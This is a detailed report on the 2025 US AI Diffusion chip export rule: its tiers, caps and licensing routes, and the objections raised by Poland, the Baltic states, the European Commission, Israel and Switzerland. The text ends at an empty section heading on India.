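# Allied and Tier 2 government objections to the US AI Diffusion rule, January to May 2025

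## What did the rule do to a country placed in Tier 2?

The AI Diffusion rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US export-control regulation that set how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, and on what terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, and published it on 15 January. As an "interim final rule", it took legal effect at once, while BIS still collected comments. The deadline for both compliance and public comments was 15 May, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May.

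The rule sorted countries into three groups, which analysts and journalists soon called tiers. Tier 1 was 18 allies and partners that could buy advanced chips without a national cap. Tier 3 was countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, which remained effectively barred from buying them. All other countries were in Tier 2 and could import advanced chips only within caps and under conditions.

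### Why the United States controls AI chips

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised processors running together for months. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best processors. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the think tank IAPS, called computing power "a key bottleneck for every major AI company in every country" and said that leaders of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba have acknowledged the effect of US restrictions.

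BIS first restricted sales to China in October 2022, arguing that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the licence requirement to further countries of concern and to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. Much of the world remained uncontrolled. In the preamble to the 2025 rule, BIS cited press and other public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in those countries to buy restricted chips. Export-control officials call this diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to a country or user that is not allowed to have them. Controls that cover only some countries leave that route open, and BIS judged a worldwide licence requirement the most effective way to deal with the risk.

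The rule required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to every destination, with some exceptions. Earlier lists had not covered countries such as Poland, so a data centre in Warsaw had been able to order the chips like any other server equipment. Under the rule, it needed a licence, an exception or advance approval from Washington.

### Who was on the list

The rule does not use the word "tier". Its legal text has only a list headed "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries", in Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the export regulations. The list names the United States, 12 partners in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) and six elsewhere (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand).

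Tier 2 covered everywhere except these countries, Macau and the arms-embargoed states. BIS never published a list of Tier 2 countries, and published counts differ. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported about 120 countries, while Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* put the number at about 150. The group was very mixed, and MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, pointed out that it included both Singapore and Yemen.

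The Tier 1 list included 10 of the European Union's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32, counting the United States. Some published counts for Europe are wrong. The 17 EU members left off were all 13 states that have joined since 2004 (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia) plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The 19 NATO members left off were Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey.

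The preamble gives two criteria for how BIS chose the 18 countries. The government must have put measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and there must be an "ecosystem" that will encourage firms to use advanced AI to advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Six pages later, BIS uses the same list in explaining its controls on AI models but changes the second criterion, saying that the ecosystem should encourage uses with "significant economic benefits". BIS did not show how any country, listed or unlisted, measured up, and governments left off the list soon complained that they had received no reasons. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. That reading is plausible, but BIS did not state it as a criterion.

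### The routes to chips

BIS set its limits in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the TPP of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The older H100, the chip usually used for comparison, has the same raw speed and so the same TPP. Dividing a limit in the rule by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents.

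| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Uses up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | up to 1,580 million | about 99,800 | Yes |
| National validated end user, per company per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | about 319,900 | No |
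| Cloud companies from Tier 1 with universal approval | 7% of the company's own computing power | varies | No |

Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer's licence-free allowance renewed every January, so one buyer could have bought about 5,100 H100-equivalents over three years without any of them counting toward the national cap. The conditions were tighter than most summaries suggested. The exporter had to ship directly to the owner of the chips, which ruled out sales through distributors, and BIS counted a corporate group as one buyer, so subsidiaries could not each claim an allowance.

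Above that size, a buyer without special status needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and would refuse applications after that. The cap of roughly 50,000 chips was a single total for the whole period to the end of 2027, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) correctly states, but many news reports treated it as annual. A line in the preamble about chips licensed "in a given calendar year" may have contributed to this confusion, but the binding text counts cumulatively from 2025. Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so Estonia was allocated as much as India. Because BIS measured computing power, newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Its 790 million TPP would have covered only about 38,000 of AMD's MI325X chips, which are rated at 20,800 TPP each.

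A government could up to double its country's cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. BIS reserved a second part of Supplement No. 5 for countries that had given these assurances. That part was blank when the rule was published, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations checked in late July, shows it was still blank.

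The largest allowance went to companies approved as national validated end users. A data-centre operator from a Tier 2 country could apply for this status, which gave it BIS's advance approval to receive chips in one named country. Its ceiling rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 at the start of 2027, so one approved company could import more than six times as much as the rest of its country combined. This ceiling is the source of the figure of 320,000 chips over two years in Defense One (2025). Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

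The price was a long list of obligations. The operator had to:

- meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard for cloud services, with some security requirements deferred to January 2026;
- remove Chinese advanced chips and certain Chinese networking equipment from its supply chain;
- vet its staff for past work with Chinese government bodies;
- report its chip inventory and current customers to BIS twice a year, and open its records to inspection.

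The guidelines also made approval depend on an arrangement between the operator's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement.

BIS wrote that it had set the quarterly ceilings on this allowance about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The remaining route to chips was through foreign cloud companies. Companies based in Tier 1 countries or the United States could apply for universal validated status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere under one approval. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country outside it, and US companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Tier 2 governments therefore had to compete with one another, since a company that put the full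 7% into each of three countries had only 4% left for all the others. Brookings objected that Washington would create an "artificial scarcity" of chips and then leave a small set of US companies to dole them out.

A company's headquarters mattered as much as its location, so the German subsidiary of a Polish company could not use Germany's exemption, because its parent was headquartered outside Tier 1. The rule also limited renting. Tier 1 firms that obtained chips under the exemption had to certify that they would not, without permission from BIS, rent them to Tier 2 companies for training models covered by the rule. The rule covered models with unpublished weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, unless published models were already as capable. It did not restrict ordinary use of finished models over the internet.

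### What the cap meant for Poland

Poland's government said that the country was using less than 10% of the limit. The cap was about 49,900 H100-equivalents (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832), so this would mean Poland was using fewer than about 5,000. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the cap, so if the government's figure describes existing stock, Poland still had its whole allocation available. Either way, BIS would not have refused a Polish licence because of the cap in 2025 unless demand had grown roughly tenfold.

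The cap did little to limit Poland's current computing, but it would have greatly constrained any plan to host a large training centre. BIS's quarterly ceilings, set a generation behind the frontier, give a rough idea of such a centre's size: 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025, 60,000 in the second, and 320,000 in 2027. By the spring of 2025, one centre would have needed more than Poland's entire cap, and by 2027 the cap would have covered less than a sixth of one. Poland would then have depended on an approved national operator or a foreign cloud company, both of which needed Washington's consent.

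### The case for the rule

In the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two reasons for the rule. It would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI to spread, and it would address "serious circumvention" of the earlier controls. Good customs enforcement in a country like Poland answers the worry about smuggling, but it does not change a policy of keeping the largest training centres in a chosen group of countries. BIS also said a staged release would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the most advanced ones spread. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds another purpose, which was to give Washington leverage in deals with individual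 governments.

The rule probably would not have affected most buyers. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet issued with the rule, states that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell under the 1,700-chip threshold, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. But this is a share of orders, not chips, and a few very large orders, which the rule did restrict, can account for much of a country's computing power.

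The AI developer Anthropic publicly backed the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed in late April, called the rule essential to curbing chip smuggling and urged the new administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic had an interest in the rule, which would also have held back foreign competitors, but that does not make its argument about smuggling wrong.

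The better argument for the rule, at least as an answer to allies, is that the caps could be raised. A government that tightened its own controls and gave assurances could double its allocation, and its companies could each qualify for far more. This gave a Tier 2 country a more definite goal than a flat ban or case-by-case licensing without published limits would have. But BIS published no checklist for the assurances, and the rule contains no procedure for moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1, however good a country's controls became. It is hard to judge whether the incentive would have worked. The list of countries with a raised cap was blank, but that proves little because governments had only four months, across a change of administration, to get onto it.

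## Why did Poland, the Baltic states and the European Commission protest?

The European governments that protested in January 2025 objected to being in Tier 2 at all, and hardly mentioned the option of a doubled cap. They wanted the US government to explain why it trusted Finland and Ireland with unlimited chips but not Estonia and Poland.

### Poland

The list came at a bad time for the Polish government. Days earlier Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, had told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories", large computing centres for AI. Notes from Poland (2025), an English-language news site, reported that the government had announced plans in November to invest 1 billion zloty (about €235 million) in the sector.

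Most of Warsaw's initial response came on 15 January and is covered in the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, said on the radio that the embassy in Washington had asked the US government why Poland was in the second tier. Gawkowski then called the decision "incomprehensible" and said he had asked the foreign minister to take urgent measures. His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it, and he told reporters that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally". Later that day, Jakub Wiśniewski, a deputy foreign minister, spoke to the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. According to the foreign ministry, the American side promised consultations at the political and technical levels.

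President Andrzej Duda, from the rival political camp, took much the same view. He said the United States had placed Poland among countries it did not consider the "most trusted", and he expected this to harm Poland. His remarks appear in translation in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), alongside those of Jarosław Królewski, a Polish start-up founder who thought the listing might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

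In a more sober appeal on 27 January, a week after Donald Trump took office, three technology associations asked the new administration to move Poland to the first category. Their letter, the Polish Information Technology Society's *A letter from the Polish ICT industry to friends in the United States*, was addressed to the US embassy in Warsaw. It cited Poland's part in the missions in Afghanistan and Iraq, its purchases of American weapons and its position on NATO's eastern border. It also acknowledged that the limits did not affect any specific AI project at the time.

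After the change of president, Polish officials appealed to the Trump administration. Standerski told a parliamentary committee on 6 February that the administration would review feedback on the limits until 15 May, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). That date was the deadline for public comments, so the review committed Washington to very little. Later in February, Gawkowski met US officials at the AI Action Summit in Paris. His ministry said the main topics were the export restrictions and Poland's plans for its semiconductor sector, as Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence* reported. Standerski later said that Gawkowski had discussed a rollback with Vice President JD Vance.

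By March, Standerski saw "a big chance" of Poland reaching Tier 1. Erling, reporting for Reuters, quoted him as calling the dialogue with the new administration "very constructive" and the Biden team's decision "irresponsible". Standerski said the Biden team had been unable to give Poland a specific reason for its place in Tier 2. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the evidence that Poland was close to an upgrade comes from Standerski himself.

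### The Baltic states

Estonia's leaders were at least as blunt. The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025) reported on 16 January that Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna had called the decision groundless, thoughtless and harmful to both the United States and the countries left off the first list. He said Estonia was working to correct the "error". Prime Minister Kristen Michal complained that "NATO's biggest contributors", among them Poland and the three Baltic states, were all on the second list. These four countries are among the biggest contributors only when defence spending is measured relative to the size of their economies.

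The reaction in Lithuania was more self-critical. Lukas Savickas, the economy and innovation minister, asked where his country had "made mistakes in recent years" and said he would put the question to the US ambassador the next day. He added that Lithuania had to fix anything it could. *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025), from the public broadcaster LRT, shows that the question quickly became a domestic argument. Juozas Olekas, deputy speaker of parliament, blamed the "verbally aggressive rhetoric" of the former foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, whose China policy he said had failed. The political analyst Tomas Janeliūnas, by contrast, said Lithuania's efforts to present itself as anti-Chinese and to cooperate with Taiwan had not seemed to affect Washington's decision.

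Lithuania fits poorly with The Diplomat's theory that the 18 Tier 1 countries were those that had aligned their China policies with Washington's. Few EU members had taken a harder public line on China, yet Lithuania was not placed in Tier 1.

By 17 January the three Baltic foreign ministers had agreed on a three-sentence text, the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. The ministers cited the paragraph of the US regulations that listed the exempt countries, and wrote that leaving several countries out risked "creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and undermining their national AI industries. They offered to work with the European Commission and the US administration. They did not mention NATO, although Michal and Tsahkna had both done so the day before. They may have focused on the single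 market because the Commission could most easily take up their case on that ground.

The other 13 EU members in Tier 2 seem to have been much quieter in public. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, mentions criticism from "a number of countries that have joined since 2004" but does not name them. It recommends that the Tier 2 members campaign together for Tier 1 status, with Poland using its presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2025.

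### The Commission and Parliament

The European Commission had protested before any of these governments, on the day BIS announced the rule. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade wrote that the EU should be able to buy advanced AI chips "without limitations", and that it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They said they had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one, which would take office a week later and was more likely to change the rule.

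The European Parliament debated the US decision on 11 February. According to its briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members had put a question to the Commission arguing that the decision divided member states into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. The debate was on an oral question without a resolution, so Parliament adopted no position of its own.

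On the same day, *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that the Commission was collecting written comments from member states and trying to coordinate a single response to BIS. It also asked governments to keep it informed of their own talks with Washington. This request was sensible because Poland was already holding such talks, and an upgrade for Poland alone would have solved Poland's problem but left the EU just as divided.

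Leopoldo Rubinacci, a deputy director-general in the Commission's trade department, told the European Parliament's trade committee on 19 February, "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice." Several members were surprised or annoyed that he did not know more, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy for responding to Donald Trump’s trade threats*. Rubinacci said the Commission wanted a negotiated solution, but that talks were on hold until the new administration settled its position on AI. This seems inconsistent with the "very constructive" dialogue Standerski described a few weeks later. Either the Americans had become more forthcoming by March, or they were friendlier to Warsaw than to Brussels, or Standerski was making the talks sound better than they were.

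European companies were still objecting as the deadline approached. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told BIS on 12 May that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally and strained the transatlantic partnership. It urged the new administration to abandon its predecessor's approach.

### How much the cap would have hurt

Almost everyone who looked at the numbers agreed that the cap would do little harm at first, including Standerski, who said so on the day of the Polish protest. PISM counted about 5,000 advanced processors in Poland, mostly in universities and research centres. These didn't count towards the cap because they were already installed.

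Estonia was even further from reaching the limit. Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, said on television that the restrictions would not hinder the country "in any way". In an interview covered by ERR News' *TalTech professor*, he said Estonia could easily import around 30,000 chips, but they would be expensive at roughly €30,000 each. His figures imply a total cost of about €900 million. He added that Estonia could still legally build a cluster as large as Europe's biggest, which was in Finland, and that it was not a bad thing for the United States to be careful about China.

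The Polish objections concerned later years. Standerski argued that uncertainty was already a problem for public procurement and planning, because the limits ran to 2027 and a new administration might change everything. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule to mean that Tier 2 countries should "forget about developing their own superintelligence". PISM concluded, more mildly, that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but not enough for private companies in a Tier 2 country to create leading ones.

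These worries are reasonable, but they concern plans that Poland did not yet have the money or hardware to carry out. The intensity of the protests makes more sense as a reaction to the rule's ranking of countries.

### Should the United States have trusted a loyal ally?

Polish and Estonian leaders cited their countries' records as allies. Small Wars Journal adds that the United States had sold Poland 32 F-35 fighter jets, which suggests that it trusted Poland to protect sensitive American technology. If so, there seems little reason to worry about a Polish data centre.

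The comparison with the F-35 is limited because each jet goes to one air force, which keeps it on a guarded base, while AI chips go to private companies, which can resell them. Even a loyal government's customs service can miss a shipment. Re-exports were a known problem in the Baltic states. LRT noted that companies there had taken part in re-exporting sanctioned goods to Russia, and Lithuanian experts suspected that this was why the Baltic states were in the second group, according to The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025). The experts also suggested that the reason could be the small size of the Baltic market.

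Export controls differ within the EU. Members share one list of controlled "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, but each country issues its own licences and enforces the controls itself. BIS could therefore have had good grounds for putting Finland and Latvia in different tiers, but it never showed that it did. Evidence of sanctions evasion through the Baltic states does not establish that evasion was worse there than in the European countries in Tier 1, and it has no bearing on Portugal or Luxembourg, which were also in Tier 2.

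Loyalty alone did not decide a country's tier. Ireland was in Tier 1 although it is not in NATO, and BIS's stated criteria were about preventing diversion and how firms would use AI. Even so, Poland had a strong complaint about procedure, because it learned of its ranking with no consultation and, by its own account and the Commission's, no reasons. Savickas had offered to fix the problem, but a country cannot do that if it does not know why it was left out of Tier 1. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, judged that the United States gave too little weight to its allies' interests "to some degree" under Biden, and that the second Trump administration had gone further.

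### Could the single market work with two classes of member?

The EU's single market lets goods, services and companies move between member states without national barriers. The rule's limits depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Polish company opening a data centre in Germany would have faced limits that a German competitor would not.

Standerski warned that the rule could also affect investment across Central and Eastern Europe, and PISM expected the limits on foreign cloud companies to hold back new data centres in Tier 2 countries. The rule would have given a company choosing between sites in Berlin and Poznań another reason to choose Berlin.

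Under the rule, a Polish university could still have rented computing power in Germany for ordinary research, because the restriction on renting applied only to training very large models. For most users in 2025, renting was probably an adequate substitute for owning the chips.

Most dual-use goods can cross the EU's internal borders without a licence, so a chip delivered to Germany could leave the EU through whichever member had the weakest controls. An American official who worried about that might agree that all 27 members belonged in one tier, but put them all in Tier 2. The single market was a reason to treat members alike, but it did not determine how much access they should have. On that question, the Commission needed its other claim, that the EU was not a security risk, which depended on how well members enforced export controls.

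### Would capped allies have bought elsewhere?

Third, industry experts told the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* that the restrictions might push affected countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). The newspaper acknowledged that the limits exceeded Poland's near-term demand.

There is little evidence that the cap would have pushed these countries to buy Chinese chips, at least in the years it covered. A country that used none of its allocation would have had no shortage to make it buy elsewhere. China was also a poor alternative because, as Tammet pointed out, it lacked significant capacity to make high-end chips. And a Polish operator that installed advanced Chinese chips would have had to remove them from its supply chain to qualify as a national validated end user, the status that allowed by far the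 largest imports.

European suppliers were not ready either. Philippe Notton, who heads SiPearl and had an obvious interest in promoting the European supercomputer processor it was designing, called the US controls "very good news" because they might alert policymakers to their dependence on American technology. But he also said in Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* that researchers would keep using Nvidia's chips as long as they worked with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and that a European rival would need far more investment. Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of the European Parliament who saw "no basis" for Poland's listing, also accepted that Europe could not yet do without American supplies.

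The warning is more believable over a decade. In March 2025, 54 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen that Europe "cannot take continued access to advanced technologies for granted" and called for more support for its chip industry. According to Sterling and Vifflin of Reuters, they blamed "recent geopolitical developments" in general, so the letter is weak evidence about the AI Diffusion rule. In February the Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", centres for training the largest models. A gigafactory in Poland would probably have reached the cap, and a government in that position would have had a real motive to look for another supplier, if a good one had existed.

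### The declaration of May 2025

BIS had said it chose countries based on their export controls, and in May 2025 all EU member states joined a political declaration on controlling exports of AI, quantum and semiconductor technology. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) linked the declaration to the dispute, writing that the United States intended to restrict exports of Nvidia processors to the EU to prevent their re-export to third countries, and that EU members had worked together to strengthen their controls and "promote trust between transatlantic partners".

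The declaration came too late to explain the rule's withdrawal. The US announced the withdrawal on 13 May, as PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reported, and Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, was not due to sign the declaration until 22 May. The Latvian ministry still described the American restrictions as upcoming, perhaps because it had drafted its text earlier or expected a replacement rule. Officials presumably began work on the declaration before the withdrawal, but the ministry did not say whether they had offered it to Washington as part of a deal.

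After the declaration, the EU still had to add the technologies to Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, its common list of controlled dual-use goods. It was acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international forum that normally agrees on such lists by consensus and includes Russia as a member. In August 2025 the EU went further in a trade deal with the United States. *EU to curb AI chip flows to China as part of US trade deal* (Bermingham, 2025) described the deal as combining $40 billion of American AI chip purchases with security standards to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern".

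## What did Israel, Switzerland and India object to, and what did they ask for?

Israel, Switzerland and India were also in Tier 2, but the European Commission did not represent them, so each made its case to the US government separately. Israel asked for an exemption, Switzerland asked to be moved to Tier 1, and Indian officials and companies mostly wanted the US government to rewrite the caps.

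### Israel

Soon after the US announced the rule, a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held an emergency session on AI. Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, head of the Defence Ministry's AI branch, told the subcommittee, "We are gradually losing our security independence." According to CTech's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*, he said the ministry had already started to bring chip purchases forward. CTech's *Israel’s defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy* reported that these included purchases planned for 2026.

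Dvir seems to have been more concerned about having to ask for chips than about the number of chips. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* explained that the ministry wanted to buy before the rule required it to tell the Americans what the processors were for. Dvir also said that talks with the United States had begun the year before and had led to a joint declaration on AI, which did not keep Israel out of Tier 2.

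Ariel Sobelman, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warned that under the rule, attempts to kill terrorists might fail because commands would take too long to execute. This seems exaggerated, since the rule did not affect chips Israel already had and required no licences for small orders.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver when they met in Washington on 7 February, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). One of its sources said Lutnick discussed the request but made no promises, and a senior administration official said, "We can't start making exceptions right now." Three days after the meeting, Netanyahu nevertheless said of freeing Israel from the restrictions, "They plan doing it."

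Netanyahu's statement is weak evidence of an American commitment. Lutnick was not yet in office, so he could not have granted a waiver himself, and Globes reported that the subject had not come up in Netanyahu's meeting with Trump. The newspaper expected Washington to demand something in return, perhaps as part of a wider Middle East agreement.

Israel is one of the closest US military partners, but Israeli experts mostly blamed its place in Tier 2 on its own controls on technology and its links with China. Globes reported that the United States had been asking Israel since 2021 for rules to stop technology leaking to China, as part of an agreement called Trusted Technology. Under Yair Lapid's government, the two countries signed a memorandum on cooperation in AI and quantum computing that mentioned export restrictions and investment monitoring. The government fell before it could sign the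 full agreement, and Netanyahu's government did not treat it as a priority. Sobelman thought completing the agreement was the key to reaching Tier 1. A source close to the defence establishment also told CTech that Israel's use of Chinese-built infrastructure had strained relations with Washington.

Orit Farkash Hacohen, who chaired the Knesset session, said the ranking showed a lack of trust in Israel's cyber and security arrangements. She was science minister when the technology talks began, so she had a reason to fault the government that let them lapse. Her explanation still fits BIS's stated concern about diversion and is probably the best one available for Israel's ranking, although BIS never confirmed it.

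That explanation works less well for the rest of Tier 2. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*, published on 12 May, said that none of the countries in the middle group, including Poland, Switzerland and India, regulated exports to China. This is wrong for at least Poland, which enforces the EU's controls on dual-use goods, and Switzerland, which has a government division for controlling industrial exports.

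By May, Israel was trying to bargain. The United States wanted it to extend its export controls to technology companies that might sell to China. According to Globes, the existing controls covered only defence products and financial technology services. The United States also wanted the Finance Ministry to supervise foreign investment in civilian companies more strictly, especially investment from China. Israel was ready to compromise and settle the matter at once, outside any trade agreement. In return for wider controls, it wanted easier chip imports and a broader partnership with the United States on technology and national security.

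Israel had trouble getting the Americans to negotiate. A senior source told Globes that Washington was preoccupied with China and "not very open to talks with Israel on the matter". Another said that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, was handling both tariffs and chip restrictions, so Israel was competing with about a hundred other countries for a deal and was not high on the list. Israel's own efforts were also uncoordinated. Its National Security Council had once managed these contacts, but now the council and two ministries were each approaching the Americans on their own initiative.

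CTech's *Trump’s AI chip policy shift poised to benefit Israel’s tech sector* gave a more optimistic forecast, that the administration's plan to replace the rule would favour key allies like Israel. Both accounts can be true, because Israel could gain from the end of the caps without getting the special agreement it wanted.

The rule would probably have done less commercial damage in Israel than the political reaction suggests. Globes expected the licence-free allowance to cover most Israeli companies and institutions. It was more concerned that the limits on cloud companies would discourage Amazon, Microsoft and Google from building data centres in Israel, and it said government ministries feared Israeli entrepreneurs would start their AI companies elsewhere. A lawyer writing in The Jerusalem Post was less worried, because Israel is better suited to designing chips than to hosting huge data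 centres. He was wrong to argue that the cap would also matter less as each chip became more powerful, because BIS capped total computing power, not the number of chips.

Several investors at the Knesset session were more concerned about problems with Israel's own AI policy, which a move to Tier 1 would not have fixed. Michael Eisenberg, a partner at the venture capital fund Aleph, complained of "government amateurism", and Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, said Israel had failed to adapt to recent advances in AI.

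### Switzerland

In a late January interview with the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*, Swiss Economics Minister Guy Parmelin called the American categories "difficult to understand" and wondered whether the reason was security or a wish to slow Swiss development (Swissinfo, *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*). He was already in contact with the United States to try to overturn the rule. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* quoted him as saying the decision would be an "own goal" for the Americans because they benefit from innovations made at ETH, the federal technology institutes.

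The newspaper also asked Parmelin whether Washington had first listed Switzerland as a trusted country and then removed it. According to Digitec, an online retailer that also publishes technology news, he avoided the question and referred to the continuing talks.

On 5 March the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) hired Akin Gump, a Washington law firm with a large lobbying business, to try to convince the US government to make Switzerland a "Tier 1" country. The contract, which Akin Gump (2025) disclosed under the US law on agents of foreign governments, set a fee of $30,000 a month. The firm would advise SECO on which officials and members of Congress to approach, meet them with or without Swiss officials, prepare talking points and draft comments to the US government.

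The arrangement became public in April, just after Trump announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods. The contract offered only separate legal advice on tariffs, at an hourly rate with a 20% discount. It did not cover lobbying against them, although Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports that Swiss newspapers said it did.

Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), a disclosure covering the first half of the year, records that the campaign began on 10 March with a meeting on the Swiss position. Over the next month, the firm repeatedly requested meetings with SECO's director, Helene Budliger Artieda, and the Swiss ambassador. It discussed the rule again on 30 April and 7 May. SECO had paid the firm $104,937.94 by the time the engagement ended on 30 June.

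Many of the contacts were with congressional staff, including staff of the Senate Commerce and House Foreign Affairs committees. Members of Congress could put pressure on the administration, but only BIS could change the list. Budliger Artieda also held talks in Washington in early April, two weeks after an earlier visit. SECO would not tell reporters whom she was meeting or whether she had made progress. By then she also had to deal with the tariffs.

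The 7 May discussions took place on the day the Commerce Department said it would replace the rule. The next day, Akin Gump requested more meetings for Swiss officials, and it was still seeking staff-level meetings in June. The Swiss may have expected the replacement to rank countries again, which would have given them a reason to keep lobbying for a better place.

Swiss researchers worried that they couldn't plan their chip purchases. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at EPFL, the federal institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that his institute was already estimating its chip needs for the next five years. He said this was "impossible to plan if you don't even know if your orders will be realised". The national supercomputing centre had enough chips for now, with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in its Alps machine. But its associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, feared that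 the restrictions could hinder an upgrade between 2028 and 2032 if they persisted.

Each Grace Hopper contains one H100-generation processor, so a second machine the size of Alps would have used a little over a fifth of the Swiss cap. The cap ran only to 2027, so the upgrade would have been at risk only if Washington had renewed the limits. Rahul Sahgal, head of the Swiss-American chamber of commerce, also worried that restrictions on research in Switzerland might lead the many US companies with research centres there to invest less.

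CH++, a non-profit that promotes science and technology, urged Swiss politicians to negotiate with Washington. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, it cited Switzerland's decades as a "dependable partner" and the country's close scientific and economic ties with the United States.

Some of the group's supporting claims were wrong. It wrote that almost all other European countries were in Tier 1, although 17 EU members were not. It also calculated that 20 large companies with 500 chips each would use 60% of a yearly quota of 16,500. The quota was not yearly, and orders of 500 chips would not have counted towards it. Swissinfo gave the quota as 16,500 chips for all three years, but at the H100's rating the total was about three times that.

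On 2 April the Swiss government announced new export controls on dual-use goods in emerging technologies, to take effect on 1 May and match those of its main trading partners. *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) attributes the change to the deadlock in multilateral export control. The change would have helped the Swiss case under BIS's diversion criterion, but there is no evidence that the government made it for that purpose.

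### India

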